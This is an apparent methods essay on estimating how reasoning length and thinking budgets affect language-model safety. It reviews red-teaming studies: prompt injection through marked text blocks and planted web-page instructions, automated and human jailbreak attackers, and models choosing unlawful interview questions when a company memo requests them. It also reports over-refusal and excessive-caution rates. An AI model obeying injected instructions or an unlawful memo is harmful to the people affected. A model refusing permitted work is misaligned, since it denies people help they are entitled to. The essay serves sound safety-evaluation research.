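1. Take the logarithm of each trace's length and predict it from the prompt's features with a linear regression, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve.
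2. Calculate R for each trace from the height of that bell curve at its actual length.
3. Regress the outcome, safe or unsafe, on length and R together, with squared terms and their product. Hirano and Imbens used ordinary regression for earnings, but a logistic one suits a yes-or-no outcome.
4. Pick a length t, calculate r(t, x) for every prompt, put t and r(t, x) into the second regression, and average the predicted unsafe rates. Repeat for other lengths.

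Suppose the first regression predicts 200 tokens for a clear request and 800 for an ambiguous one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. A trace of 300 tokens then has a score of 0.57 for the clear request and 0.12 for the ambiguous one. At 800 tokens, the scores are 0.02 for the clear request and 0.80 for the ambiguous one. The score of 0.02 means that hardly any clear requests produce traces of that length, so the estimate for clear requests at 800 tokens would depend almost entirely on the form of the second regression.

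Hirano and Imbens stress that the second regression has no causal meaning by itself. The effect of length appears only after the averaging in the last step.

Hirano and Imbens tried the method on 237 lottery winners in Massachusetts to see how prize size affected later earnings. The prizes were random, but people with larger prizes were less likely to answer the survey, so prize size correlated with background characteristics among those who did. The prizes were also heavily skewed, so they took logarithms, and trace lengths probably need the same treatment. To check balance, they divided the prizes into three ranges and compared 13 characteristics across them. Before adjustment, at least 14 of the 39 comparisons showed a significant difference. When they compared only winners with similar scores, 2 did, about as many as expected by chance.

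The method depends on an assumption that Hirano and Imbens call weak unconfoundedness:

Y(t) ⊥ T | X for every t.

Y(t) is the outcome a prompt would have at length t, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Among prompts with the same features, the actual length must carry no information about how safe the answer would be at any given length. Unmeasured ambiguity breaks this assumption. So does reverse causation, where an early decision to refuse affects the length, and matching on prompt features cannot correct for it. Repeated sampling also suffers from reverse causation, but matching has the further problem of any remaining differences between prompts.

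### Difficulty groups in mathematics

Researchers have stratified prompts by difficulty to study how reasoning length relates to accuracy. In *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025) gave 4,428 Olympiad-level problems to three versions of OpenAI's reasoning models and used the benchmark's difficulty ratings to divide the problems into four tiers. Harder tiers had longer reasoning traces, but accuracy also fell with length within each tier. In a logistic regression that controlled for tier and branch of mathematics, each additional 1,000 reasoning tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.2 percentage points for o1-mini, 2.0 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.8 for o3-mini at high effort.

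Ballon and colleagues offer two explanations. Longer chains of reasoning may have more chances to go wrong, or models may reason longer on problems they can't solve. If the second is right, the tiers haven't removed all the confounding, because problems in one tier still differ in how hard they are for a particular model. Finer difficulty levels gave similar results, but those levels came from the same ratings, so they would miss the same differences. Some of the longest traces may also have hit the token cap and counted as wrong for that reason.

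*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar pattern on mathematics benchmarks, after excluding unfinished traces. Harder questions led to longer traces, but within each difficulty group, correct answers typically had shorter traces than incorrect ones. Questions within a group may still differ in difficulty, which could explain part of this gap too.

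In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) give evidence of how much a difficulty label can miss. They used two sets of mathematics questions and sampled ten answers to each question from each of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, R1-Distill and R1-Preview. They labelled a question easy for a model if all ten of its answers were right, hard if all ten were wrong, and medium otherwise. Then they compared questions that were easy for both models with questions that were easy for only one.

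| Model, on the MATH questions | Mean tokens, easy for both models | Mean tokens, easy for this model only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Preview | 1,691 | 2,833 |
| R1-Distill | 2,323 | 3,126 |

Among the questions that R1-Preview answered correctly all ten times, its responses were 68% longer on those that weren't easy for R1-Distill. The label "easy" evidently covered quite different questions, and this difference was visible in R1-Distill's results but not in R1-Preview's own accuracy. This is a good reason for a safety study to include other models' unsafe rates among the features used to match prompts.

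The pattern was weaker on the school-level problems of GSM8K, where R1-Distill's responses were slightly shorter on questions that only it found easy, but the difference wasn't significant. Hard questions showed no consistent pattern. One possible reason is that Su and colleagues capped responses at 8,000 tokens. Wrong answers on MATH averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so many probably reached the cap.

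A difficulty label based on ten samples is also noisy. A model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 35% chance of getting all ten samples right, in which case the question would count as easy.

### Circular difficulty labels

Difficulty labels like those of Su and colleagues become circular if the same answers supply both the label and the outcome. Suppose all prompts are equally hard, half of all traces are long, and answers are unsafe after 70% of short traces and 30% of long ones. A researcher draws two traces per prompt and groups the prompts by how many of the two answers were unsafe. Half the prompts have either no unsafe answers or two, and in those groups the unsafe rate is the same for short and long traces. The other half have one unsafe answer, and there the unsafe rate is still 40 points lower for long traces. The average difference across all prompts is therefore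 20 points, half the true difference.

Some of what He and colleagues found follows from how they grouped their questions. They counted a question as hard only if the model solved it at most 25% of the time, so average accuracy in that group had to be low.

Drawing separate samples for the label removes this error but leaves another. If long reasoning causes unsafe answers, a prompt that always produces long traces will have a high unsafe rate because of their length. The researcher will label the prompt difficult, and adjusting for difficulty will then remove part of the effect of length. Su and colleagues also note that long responses might introduce errors that make a question look harder than it is. Another model's unsafe rate is less prone to this error, although two models with similar training may produce long traces on the same prompts. Another model's trace length is a worse choice,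 because length followed difficulty only loosely in the mazes of Palod and colleagues.

### When one label in five is wrong

Suppose the researcher in the worked example of a reversal must rely on a classifier that mislabels 20% of clear requests as ambiguous and 20% of ambiguous ones as clear, regardless of trace length or answer safety. Of the 260 long traces labelled "clear", 80 come from clear requests and 180 from ambiguous ones. The expected number of unsafe answers is therefore 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 360 = 73.6, a rate of 28.3%. The same calculation gives the other rates.

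| Label | Unsafe rate, long traces | Unsafe rate, short traces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Clear" | 28.3% | 6.2% |
| "Ambiguous" | 39.0% | 18.8% |

Long traces look worse under both labels, although they are safer for both kinds of request. With equal weights, the difference is +21.1 points, compared with +26.7 unadjusted and a true difference of −6.5. A label that is right four times out of five therefore removes only about a sixth of the bias. The balance check would not detect this, because it uses the same labels. Among prompts labelled "clear", 69% of those with long traces are really ambiguous, compared with 3% of those with short traces.

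| Share of labels that are wrong | Difference after stratifying (long − short) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | −6.5 points |
| 1% | −3.1 points |
| 2% | −0.2 points |
| 5% | +6.6 points |
| 10% | +13.7 points |
| 20% | +21.1 points |

In this example, the labels have to be at least 98% accurate to get the direction right. The requirement is this strict because 90% of ambiguous requests draw long traces and only 10% of clear ones do. If the shares were 70% and 30%, labels that were wrong 20% of the time would remove about a third of the bias, but long traces would still look worse.

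Epidemiologists call this problem *residual confounding*. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* quotes an older warning that error rates "as low as 10% can prevent adequate control of confounding". It also describes how a precisely measured factor with no effect can appear to be the cause when the true cause is measured badly. Safety studies run the same risk because token counts are exact and ambiguity ratings are rough. The remaining bias can be in either direction. According to *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions*, measurement error exaggerates the apparent effect of an exposure when the exposure and the confounder rise together and both push the outcome in the same direction. If ambiguous prompts lead to both longer traces and more unsafe answers, this error makes long traces look more harmful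 than they are.

Real labels could easily be this poor, given how often language models disagreed about the samples in BeaverTails. Using more raters helps if their mistakes are independent. If each rater is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time with three raters and 2% with nine. In practice, raters tend to get the same prompts wrong, so the gain would be smaller.

A researcher who knows the error rate can also calculate the true counts from the labelled ones. Using a rate of exactly 20% recovers the original table, but the correction is sensitive to small errors in that rate. If the researcher assumes 18%, the adjusted difference is +2.7 points, which still has the wrong sign.

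### How much hidden confounding would explain the result

A sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to account for an estimate. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, start from a limit on the damage that such a confounder can do. If it multiplies the unsafe rate by at most a, and is at most b times as common among prompts with long traces, it can inflate the ratio between the two unsafe rates by a factor of no more than

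ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b equal and solving for the value that would produce the whole observed ratio, RR, gives the *E-value*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the researcher takes the inverse before calculating the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding's main example is a study where formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breast-fed ones. The E-value is 7.2, so a confounder such as smoking would need a 7.2-fold association with both feeding and death to explain away the finding.

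With the faulty labels, stratification gave average unsafe rates of 33.6% after long traces and 12.5% after short ones, a ratio of 2.7. The E-value is 2.7 + √(2.7 × 1.7) = 4.8. VanderWeele and Ding recommend also calculating the E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1, which is about 2.15 here and gives 3.7. The finding is wrong, even though both E-values would look reassuring in a medical study. The true difference, 21% against 27.5%, has an E-value of only 1.9 and looks fragile.

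The formula is sound, but it doesn't measure how much confounding there actually is. In the invented counts, ambiguity multiplies the unsafe rate by 10 among short traces and by 20 among long ones. Within the group labelled "clear", ambiguity is also about 26 times as common among long traces as among short ones. Few unmeasured factors in medicine are that strong, but prompts can differ far more than patients do. VanderWeele and Ding caution that measurement error needs separate attention. A safety researcher should compare the E-value with the differences between kinds of prompt in the same data. If unsafe rates vary tenfold across harm categories, an E-value of 4.8 gives little assurance that confounding doesn't explain the result.

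### Using matching alongside repeated samples

A small amount of resampling can test whether matching has worked. The researcher picks a few hundred logged prompts at random and draws 20 traces for each. They then average the within-prompt difference across all the prompts and compare it with the matched estimate for the same prompts. If matching gives +21 points and resampling gives −6, the matching features probably leave out something important about the prompts. Agreement between the two estimates is less conclusive, because reverse causation affects both methods.

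Prompt features also help apply a benchmark result to a different mix of prompts. Suppose that in a within-prompt study, the unsafe rate after long traces is 2 points lower for hacking requests, 4 points higher for fraud and 12 points lower for copyright, counting prompts with uniform outcomes as zero. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the average difference is −3.3 points. If the harmful requests in a deployed model's logs are 70% hacking, 25% fraud and 5% copyright, the average difference is 0.7 × (−2) + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × (−12) = −1.0 points.

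This calculation assumes that the requests in each category resemble those in the benchmark, which may not hold if real users write differently from benchmark authors. Labelling errors matter much less here than in matching, because mislabelling some of the logged requests would change the weights, but each of the three differences would still come from comparing traces of the same prompt.

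## Measuring safety at several thinking budgets

Repeated sampling and matching both compare traces whose lengths were not fixed in advance, so a trace may be short because the model had already reached a refusal. An experimenter can avoid this problem by setting the thinking budget before the trace begins, so that the budget can't depend on what the model generates. If every prompt runs at every budget, ambiguous requests are also equally common at each one.

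Plotting the unsafe rate against several budgets, with the prompts held the same, gives a *dose-response curve*, a name borrowed from drug trials. The difference between two points on the curve estimates

P(unsafe | do(high budget)) − P(unsafe | do(low budget)).

A developer choosing a default thinking budget needs to know how the budget affects safety. This isn't quite the same as the effect of reasoning length, because changing the budget can change other things too.

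### Running every prompt at every budget

Suppose a researcher wants to compare four thinking budgets using 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They run each prompt ten times at each budget, for 16,000 runs in total. They keep the model version and temperature fixed and randomize the order of the runs, so that a silent update to a hosted model would affect all budgets about equally. The grader sees the request and the final answer but not the budget.

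The harmful prompts give a curve of unsafe rates, and the harmless prompts give a curve of over-refusal rates. If the unsafe rate falls from 30% to 24% as the budget grows, but over-refusal rises from 5% to 15%, the model may just be refusing more harmful and harmless prompts alike. Ri and colleagues saw this kind of shift when they switched thinking on in GPT-OSS-20B.

To compare two budgets, the researcher subtracts each prompt's unsafe rate at the low budget from its rate at the high budget, then averages the differences. This method can detect an effect even when a prompt's answers are all safe or all unsafe within each budget. For example, a prompt with ten safe answers at the low budget and ten unsafe answers at the high budget adds a difference of 100 percentage points. Comparing long and short traces within either budget would show no difference in safety for that prompt.

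Ten answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence, and the margin of error has to allow for that. Suppose about 30% of answers are unsafe at both budgets, and differences between prompts account for 80% of the variation. Treating all the answers to harmful prompts as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for the difference between two budgets. Allowing for differences between prompts, but ignoring that both budgets used the same prompts, gives 4.1 points. Comparing the budgets within each prompt gives 1.0 point if the true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 2.2 points if that standard deviation is 30 points. Treating the answers as independent can therefore make the standard error too large or too small.

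A *cluster bootstrap* is a simple way to get the right margin of error. The researcher draws whole prompts at random, with replacement, keeps all of each prompt's answers at every budget, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. If some prompts are variants of one another, the researcher should draw whole families of variants instead. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 285 prompts made by varying 34 basic scenes, so it clustered its errors by scene.

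### What each kind of budget changes besides length

| Method | What the experimenter does | What else can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort setting | Asks the model for more or less reasoning | System prompt, temperature, style of the answer |
| Off switch | Supplies an empty trace or a different template | Template, temperature |
| Token cap | Closes the trace after a set number of tokens | The model answers from an unfinished argument |
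| Forced extension | Blocks the end of the trace and adds a word such as "Wait" | The added word invites second thoughts |

Effort settings come closest to what users do, but changing the setting can also change other things. GPT-OSS takes its effort level from a line in the system prompt, so the prompt differs slightly at high effort. Other differences come from the company's interface. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had to raise the temperature of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0 to 1 when they turned on thinking. Li and colleagues compared two settings for the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and the lower one both disabled thinking and requested low effort on the output.

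Switching thinking off is a bigger change for some models than for others. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", reports that Qwen3's off setting differs from its thinking template only by an empty thinking block. Qwen's developers trained it to answer with or without thinking. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models always think, so forcing an empty block on them creates a situation they weren't trained for.

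Token caps and forced extensions both set the reasoning length artificially. A cap may cut the trace after the model has listed the reasons to help but before it reaches the reasons to refuse, so the answer is based only on the reasons to help. A cap also affects only traces that would have exceeded it. A 500-token cap leaves a 200-token refusal unchanged but removes two-thirds of a 1,500-token trace, so the measured effect comes entirely from prompts that draw long traces.

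After cutting the trace, the experimenter has to get the model to answer. Qwen3 has its own stop phrase, but it mentions limited time, which might itself affect the answer, so Kou and colleagues tried closing the trace with and without it. With thinking capped at 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-8B took "some" to mean "not all" in a smaller share of answers than with thinking off. The gap was 21.8 points with the phrase and 24.4 points without it. The phrase made little difference there, but a safety study should run the same check.

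Forced extension is often called *budget forcing*, after a method that Muennighoff and colleagues published in 2025. Whenever the model generates the marker that ends its trace, the software removes it and may add "Wait" so that the model continues. If safety improves, the cause could be the extra tokens or the repeated hint from "Wait" that something is wrong. Running a second version with a neutral word such as "So" would help separate the two effects.

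### Requested budget first, tokens used second

The main result should compare answers by the thinking budget the researcher requested, regardless of how many tokens the model used. Medical researchers likewise compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, including patients who stopped taking it. Grouping answers by tokens used would again mix the effect of reasoning length with that of prompt difficulty, because the long group would contain more ambiguous prompts and the short group more early refusals.

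The number of tokens used is still worth reporting because it shows whether the setting changed how long the model reasoned. Nghiem and colleagues measured it in a test where models acting as hiring assistants had to pick 25 interview questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal employment law. One version of the prompt included a company policy memo that called for questions on unlawful topics. With the memo, moving from low to high effort roughly doubled the mean reasoning trace of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2,058 to 4,295 tokens, but lengthened that of Qwen3 235B by only 11%, from 4,452 to 4,933.

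Qwen3's share of unlawful questions hardly changed either, at 35.1% with low effort and 35.0% with high effort. But the token counts show that the model did very little extra reasoning at high effort, so we can't conclude from this comparison that more reasoning would have no effect.

### Estimating the effect per 1,000 tokens

Some researchers will want the effect of length itself. Suppose traces average 400 tokens at the low budget and 1,400 at the high one, and the unsafe rates are 30% and 24%. Dividing the change in the unsafe rate by the change in mean length gives

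(24% − 30%) / (1,400 − 400) = −6 points per 1,000 tokens.

This is an *instrumental-variable ratio*. The budget is the instrument, something that changes trace length but doesn't depend on the prompt or the model's decision.

The ratio measures the effect of length only if the budget affects safety through length alone. If the high setting also adds a line to the system prompt that lowers the unsafe rate by 4 points regardless of trace length, then length accounts for only 2 of the 6 points, and its true effect is −2 points per 1,000 tokens. If the line instead raises the unsafe rate by 4 points, the effect of length is −10 points per 1,000 tokens. The main results would be the same in both cases. Capping both settings at the same short length provides a partial check, because any remaining difference must come from something other than length.

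A side effect of the effort setting distorts the ratio more when the change in length is small. When the prompt contained a hiring manager's memo instead of the company policy, Qwen3 235B's traces averaged 2,605 tokens at low effort and 2,720 at high effort, and its share of unlawful questions fell from 12.0% to 11.5%. The ratio of about −4 points per 1,000 tokens looks substantial, but it is calculated from a change of half a point over 115 tokens, so a trivial side effect of the setting, or chance, could account for all of it.

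Even when the assumption holds, the ratio gives more weight to prompts whose traces lengthen more. In an invented example, the high budget adds 200 tokens on clear requests, with no effect on safety, and 1,800 tokens on ambiguous ones, lowering their unsafe rate by 12 points. With equal numbers of each, the average trace lengthens by 1,000 tokens and the average unsafe rate falls by 6 points, so the ratio is again −6 points per 1,000 tokens, although the slope is zero for clear requests and −6.7 for ambiguous ones. The calculation also assumes that a higher budget doesn't shorten the trace on any prompt, which may not hold for settings that offer only soft guidance.

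For these reasons the ratio is best kept as a supplement to the effect of the budget, which needs none of these assumptions.

### Early results from OpenAI's o1 models

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) reports how OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, both now several generations old, responded to attacks when asked for different amounts of reasoning. The researchers changed only the amount of reasoning they requested and did no extra training against the attacks.

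Most of the tasks had an unambiguous right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker could write almost anything. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. On these tasks, attacks generally succeeded less often as the model reasoned more, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

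The decline wasn't always steady. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest amounts of reasoning, succeeded more often at somewhat higher ones, and failed again at the highest. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction. A model in a safety test might likewise look safe at a low budget because it hasn't reasoned enough to do what the attacker wants.

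Results on harmful requests were mixed. One test combined 60 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT with 35 known jailbreak techniques and scored each request by the worst tenth of the model's responses. Safety on this measure improved almost steadily with more reasoning. In another test, an automated attacker could rewrite each request up to 25 times, learning from its failures. The attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however much the model reasoned.

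Zaremba and colleagues attribute the second result to ambiguity. The attacker often first removed any sign of harmful intent, leaving a question that the model's policies might well allow, but the grader compared the answer with the original harmful request. The flat curve may therefore reflect a mismatch between the grading and the policies more than a failure of reasoning.

The researchers also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five requested levels of reasoning. The attackers didn't know which level they faced, and the order was random. At each level they continued until they had 20 successful attacks. The researchers then tried each of these attacks at the other four levels.

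| Measure | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The number of attempts doubled from level 1 to level 5, but nearly all of the increase came between levels 1 and 2 and between levels 4 and 5. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2.4 attempts at level 1 and 4.9 at level 5. The differences among levels 2, 3 and 4 could easily be due to chance, and the difference between levels 1 and 5 is only about twice its standard error.

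The attackers adapted their prompts to each level, so this part of the study measures how hard attackers have to work rather than the unsafe rate on a fixed set of prompts. The bottom row is closer to a dose-response curve, but level 1 was tested on attacks that had already succeeded at higher levels, while level 5 was tested on attacks that had succeeded at lower ones. If the attacks that succeeded at higher levels were stronger, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of reasoning. Comparing levels 1 and 5 only on attacks found at levels 2 to 4 would remove the problem.

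Zaremba and colleagues also recorded how much the models reasoned. One attack worked by getting the model to reason less than requested, and was much more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview. Most of the other attacks didn't noticeably change the amount of reasoning. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on runs with unusually long reasoning than on typical runs. This is another reason to distinguish the amount of reasoning requested from the amount used.

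### When removing the reasoning makes answers safer

Experiments on DeepSeek-R1 models seem to contradict the o1 results. Jiang and colleagues compared the models' normal behaviour with three alternatives. ZeroThink supplied an empty trace, and LessThink supplied a one-sentence trace saying that the model could answer without much thought. MoreThink used budget forcing, which blocked the model from ending its trace until it had tried ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

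All three alternatives were safer than the default, and ZeroThink was the safest. The unsafe rate was lowest with no reasoning, highest at the natural length, and lower again when the researchers forced the model to continue. Anyone who compared the default only with ZeroThink would conclude that reasoning is dangerous, but would conclude that it helps if the only comparison were with MoreThink.

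These four conditions differ in more than length, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. LessThink inserts text the model didn't write into the trace, and MoreThink repeatedly prompts the model to reconsider. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the additional reasoning in MoreThink gives the model a chance to reflect on unsafe ideas, but the prompting could have the same effect without many extra tokens. If the grader reads the trace, an empty one contains nothing to mark as unsafe, which favours ZeroThink even when the final answers are no safer.

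Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, capped the reasoning of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models at lengths from 1,024 tokens down to single digits, and also switched it off. On StrongREJECT, the unsafe rate fell almost steadily as the cap shrank and was lowest with no reasoning. They write that trace length has a positive correlation with safety, but they probably meant a negative one, since their separate comparison of thinking on and off agrees with the StrongREJECT results.

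| Distilled DeepSeek-R1 model | StrongREJECT, on | StrongREJECT, off | WildJailbreak, on | WildJailbreak, off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 70.9% | 3.1% | 79.6% | 24.8% |
| 8B | 32.3% | 3.6% | 71.1% | 27.0% |
| 14B | 53.7% | 0.5% | 66.8% | 14.5% |

On WildJailbreak, by contrast, the unsafe rate stayed high at every cap from 1,024 down to 32 tokens, then dropped sharply at the shortest lengths. Switching the reasoning off lowered the rate by 44 to 55 points, much more than shortening it from 1,024 tokens to 32. Comparing only those two caps would have shown little effect.

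The fall in unsafe rates is too large to be a grading artefact, but Chen and colleagues don't report over-refusal at the different caps, so the models may also have refused many more harmless requests without thinking. They did lose ability, as the 7B model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 50.0% to 19.3%.

Differences in training could explain why reasoning helped o1 and hurt these models. Zaremba and colleagues relied on what the o1 models had learned about OpenAI's policies in safety training, which the models could apply as they reasoned. The distilled models learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning and may have had little such knowledge. If so, we can't infer much from either result about how a longer trace would affect a model with different training.

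### Unlawful interview questions at three effort levels

Nghiem and colleagues tested three newer models on a task where the unsafe choice was to follow the employer's instructions. They ran each model 100 times per effort setting, using five random seeds for each of 20 jobs. The table gives the share of unlawful questions when the prompt included the company policy memo.

| Model | Off | Low effort | High effort |
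| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.4% | 80.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 20.0% | 35.1% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 17.3% | 22.8% |

All three models picked more unlawful questions on average at low effort than with thinking off. Nghiem and colleagues paired the runs by job and seed and used a sign test, which counts how many pairs went up and down. The increase was statistically significant for Gemini and Qwen3 but not for Sonnet, whose temperature changed along with its thinking. They didn't test low against high effort, which would be a cleaner comparison for Sonnet because its temperature was 1 at both levels.

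The paired tests improve on comparing averages, but they treat all 100 pairs as independent. Each job appears five times, and Gemini and Qwen3 ran at temperature 0, so runs for the same job were probably quite similar. Clustering by job would weaken the evidence somewhat. Qwen3's result would probably remain significant, since its p-value is about 10⁻¹², but Gemini's is less secure.

A sign test also ignores the size of each change. When the prompt contained the hiring manager's memo, Gemini's average share of unlawful questions fell from 51.1% with thinking off to 35.5% at low effort, but the median change was zero and the sign test was not significant (p = 0.35). A fairly small number of large falls would produce this pattern. If the goal is to estimate the average unsafe rate, the average paired difference with a clustered margin of error is a better summary.

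Gemini's results with the policy memo also show the limits of a single figure per 1,000 tokens. The change from off to low effort is +8.1 points per 1,000 tokens if the off setting produced no reasoning, which Nghiem and colleagues couldn't verify. From low to high effort, it is −3.9.

Nghiem and colleagues conclude that more reasoning made Gemini and Qwen3 more likely to follow a memo that looked authoritative. When the prompt contained only the job description, all three models picked almost no unlawful questions at any setting. The effect of a thinking budget can therefore depend on what the prompt contains, and an average over a mixed benchmark would hide this.

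### Excessive caution at every effort setting

Li and colleagues tested more effort levels than the other studies here did, but their benchmark, ProtectionBench, contains no harmful requests. Each prompt describes an everyday mishap, such as an e-book reader falling into shallow water where a healthy dog is standing, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. Li and colleagues recorded how often it chose a person or animal in little danger over an object about to be damaged. This mistake is closer to over-refusal than to harmful help.

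GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, made this choice in 31.1% of answers with no thinking, 6.4% at low effort and 3.7% at medium. At the three highest settings, the rate stayed between 2.5% and 3.2%. Most of the drop occurred between no thinking and low effort, so a comparison of medium with maximum effort would have shown almost no difference.

The pattern differed in other models. MiniMax M3 made the choice 44.2% of the time with thinking disabled, 46.3% at its low setting, and 5.1% when it set its own amount of thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 made it 7.1% of the time at the reduced setting and 7.5% at the default. Li and colleagues conclude that more effort was associated with fewer such choices in several models, but that no single dose-response pattern fits them all.

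The researchers also cut reasoning traces at 64, 128 and 256 tokens, using eight scenes in which models often put the person or animal first. Shorter traces usually led to fewer such choices, the opposite of the pattern across effort settings. Qwen3.5-27B put the person or animal first 65.6% of the time with its full trace and 28.1% to 37.5% with a cut one. Across all 285 prompts, however, turning its thinking on had lowered the rate from 46.8% to 27.5%.

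For Qwen3.5-27B, this reversal seems to come mainly from the selected scenes or the added questions, rather than from the cutting. In the eight-scene test, the model first answered separate questions about the risk to each side. Li and colleagues had earlier tested the same scenes and questions using the model's ordinary thinking switch. Among conversations in which the model had ranked the risks correctly, it put the person or animal first 57.8% of the time with thinking on and 22.6% with it off. The switch and the cuts therefore had effects in the same direction when the scenes and questions were the same.

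### Why two budgets are not enough

Kou and colleagues' study of language gives the clearest example of a curve that changes direction. A listener who hears "some students passed" usually infers that not all of them did, although the sentence would be literally true if everyone had passed. The researchers measured how often Qwen3-8B made such inferences at several token caps. The table shows how the rate at each cap differs from the rate with thinking off.

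| Thinking budget | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 tokens | +37.2 points | +4.0 points |
| 512 tokens | +5.1 points | −15.2 points |
| 1,024 tokens | −21.8 points | −31.3 points |
| Natural length | −28.2 points | −36.4 points |

For "some", a study that compared thinking off with a 128-token cap would find a large increase, one that used a 512-token cap would find little change, and one that let the model finish would find a large decrease. Each result would be correct for the budgets tested. A regression with a single slope would also miss the rise, even if it included every budget.

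Cutting the model's natural traces at different points suggests why the curve bends. In 67% of Qwen3-8B's traces for "some", the model would have answered "not all" if cut off at some early point, but it gave the literal reading at the end. It seems to have started with the everyday meaning and then reasoned its way to the literal one. The larger Qwen3-32B showed only the fall, so the curve's shape depends on the model as well as the task.

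A safety curve could bend in the same way if a model tended to look for ways to help before it noticed the harm. A short budget would then make its answers less safe than no reasoning, and a longer one would make them safer. To detect this, a researcher could test the model with thinking off, with caps that double from 128 to 2,048 tokens, and with no cap. A cap has no effect on traces that end before reaching it, so the researcher should first measure the uncapped traces and set most of the caps below their typical length.

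## Why natural length and requested length can give opposite results

Zaremba and colleagues found that asking OpenAI's o1 models for more reasoning generally made attacks on them less likely to succeed. But at every requested level except the lowest, attacks did better on runs with unusually long reasoning (the 5% that used the most compute) than on the median run.

Zaremba and colleagues call this pattern "nerd sniping" and think the model became trapped in unproductive loops. They sampled many prompts several times each, but describe ranking instances within a requested level, not within a prompt. The comparison therefore appears to mix prompts, so difficulty remains a possible confounder.

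Some of the attacks could have produced the pattern by themselves. The automated attacker occasionally found prompts that distracted the model into reasoning about unrelated tasks, which could use an abnormally large amount of compute. If one attack in 20 works this way and succeeds half the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, the longest 5% of runs would come mostly from these distracting attacks. The gap in success rate between those runs and the others could then approach 40 percentage points, even if length made no difference on any single prompt. Ranking runs by length within each prompt would fix this, but each prompt would need at least 20 runs to have even one in its top 5%.

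### Longer traces with less consistent errors

Natural and requested length can still give opposite results when researchers do compare traces of the same question. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models repeat the same mistakes or make different ones each time. They divide a model's error into bias, which stays the same from sample to sample, and variance, which doesn't. Their main measure is

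error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance),

which is 0 if the model always errs in the same way and 1 if its errors follow no consistent direction.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in error-incoherence. Suppose one model always answers the first of two questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to the second. Its accuracy is 50% and its error-incoherence is 0. Another model answers each question correctly half the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer. Its accuracy is also 50%, but its error-incoherence is 0.5 if the researcher measures error by squared distance.

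Hägele and colleagues drew at least 30 samples per question and split them at that question's median length. They measured length in reasoning tokens on GPQA, a science test, and in actions on SWE-bench, where a coding agent fixes real software bugs and unit tests check its work. On both benchmarks, the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy.

Requesting more reasoning on GPQA, by contrast, raised accuracy, and it slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The difference between naturally long and short traces was much larger than the difference between reasoning budgets. But the split by natural length measures an association, and whatever made a trace long may also have made its answer erratic. The larger difference therefore doesn't show that natural length has more influence on the answer.

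The GPQA split also mixes runs of different prompts. The 30 samples came from ten sets of worked examples placed before the question, with three samples per set. An unhelpful set could make the trace longer and the answer less stable. SWE-bench avoids this problem, but an agent whose first fix fails will probably take more actions, so the failure may be causing the extra length.

These results also don't show that longer traces are less safe. If the same pattern held for harmful requests, the unsafe rate would be about the same after long and short traces, but the failures would be spread differently. The model would fail occasionally on many prompts instead of every time on a few.

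Hägele and colleagues tested questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They sorted these questions by average reasoning length, rather than splitting each question's samples by length, and found that error-incoherence was higher for questions that drew longer reasoning. They acknowledge that this sorting selects for difficulty. The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* describes the sorting as the basis of the main experiment and argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined.

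Other results in the paper support the concern about difficulty. Average reasoning lengths on GPQA questions correlated across models from different companies, so something about the questions must influence length. Human difficulty labels didn't capture this influence well, since average lengths were similar in the three hardest categories. Matching questions on those labels would probably have left much of the confounding in place.

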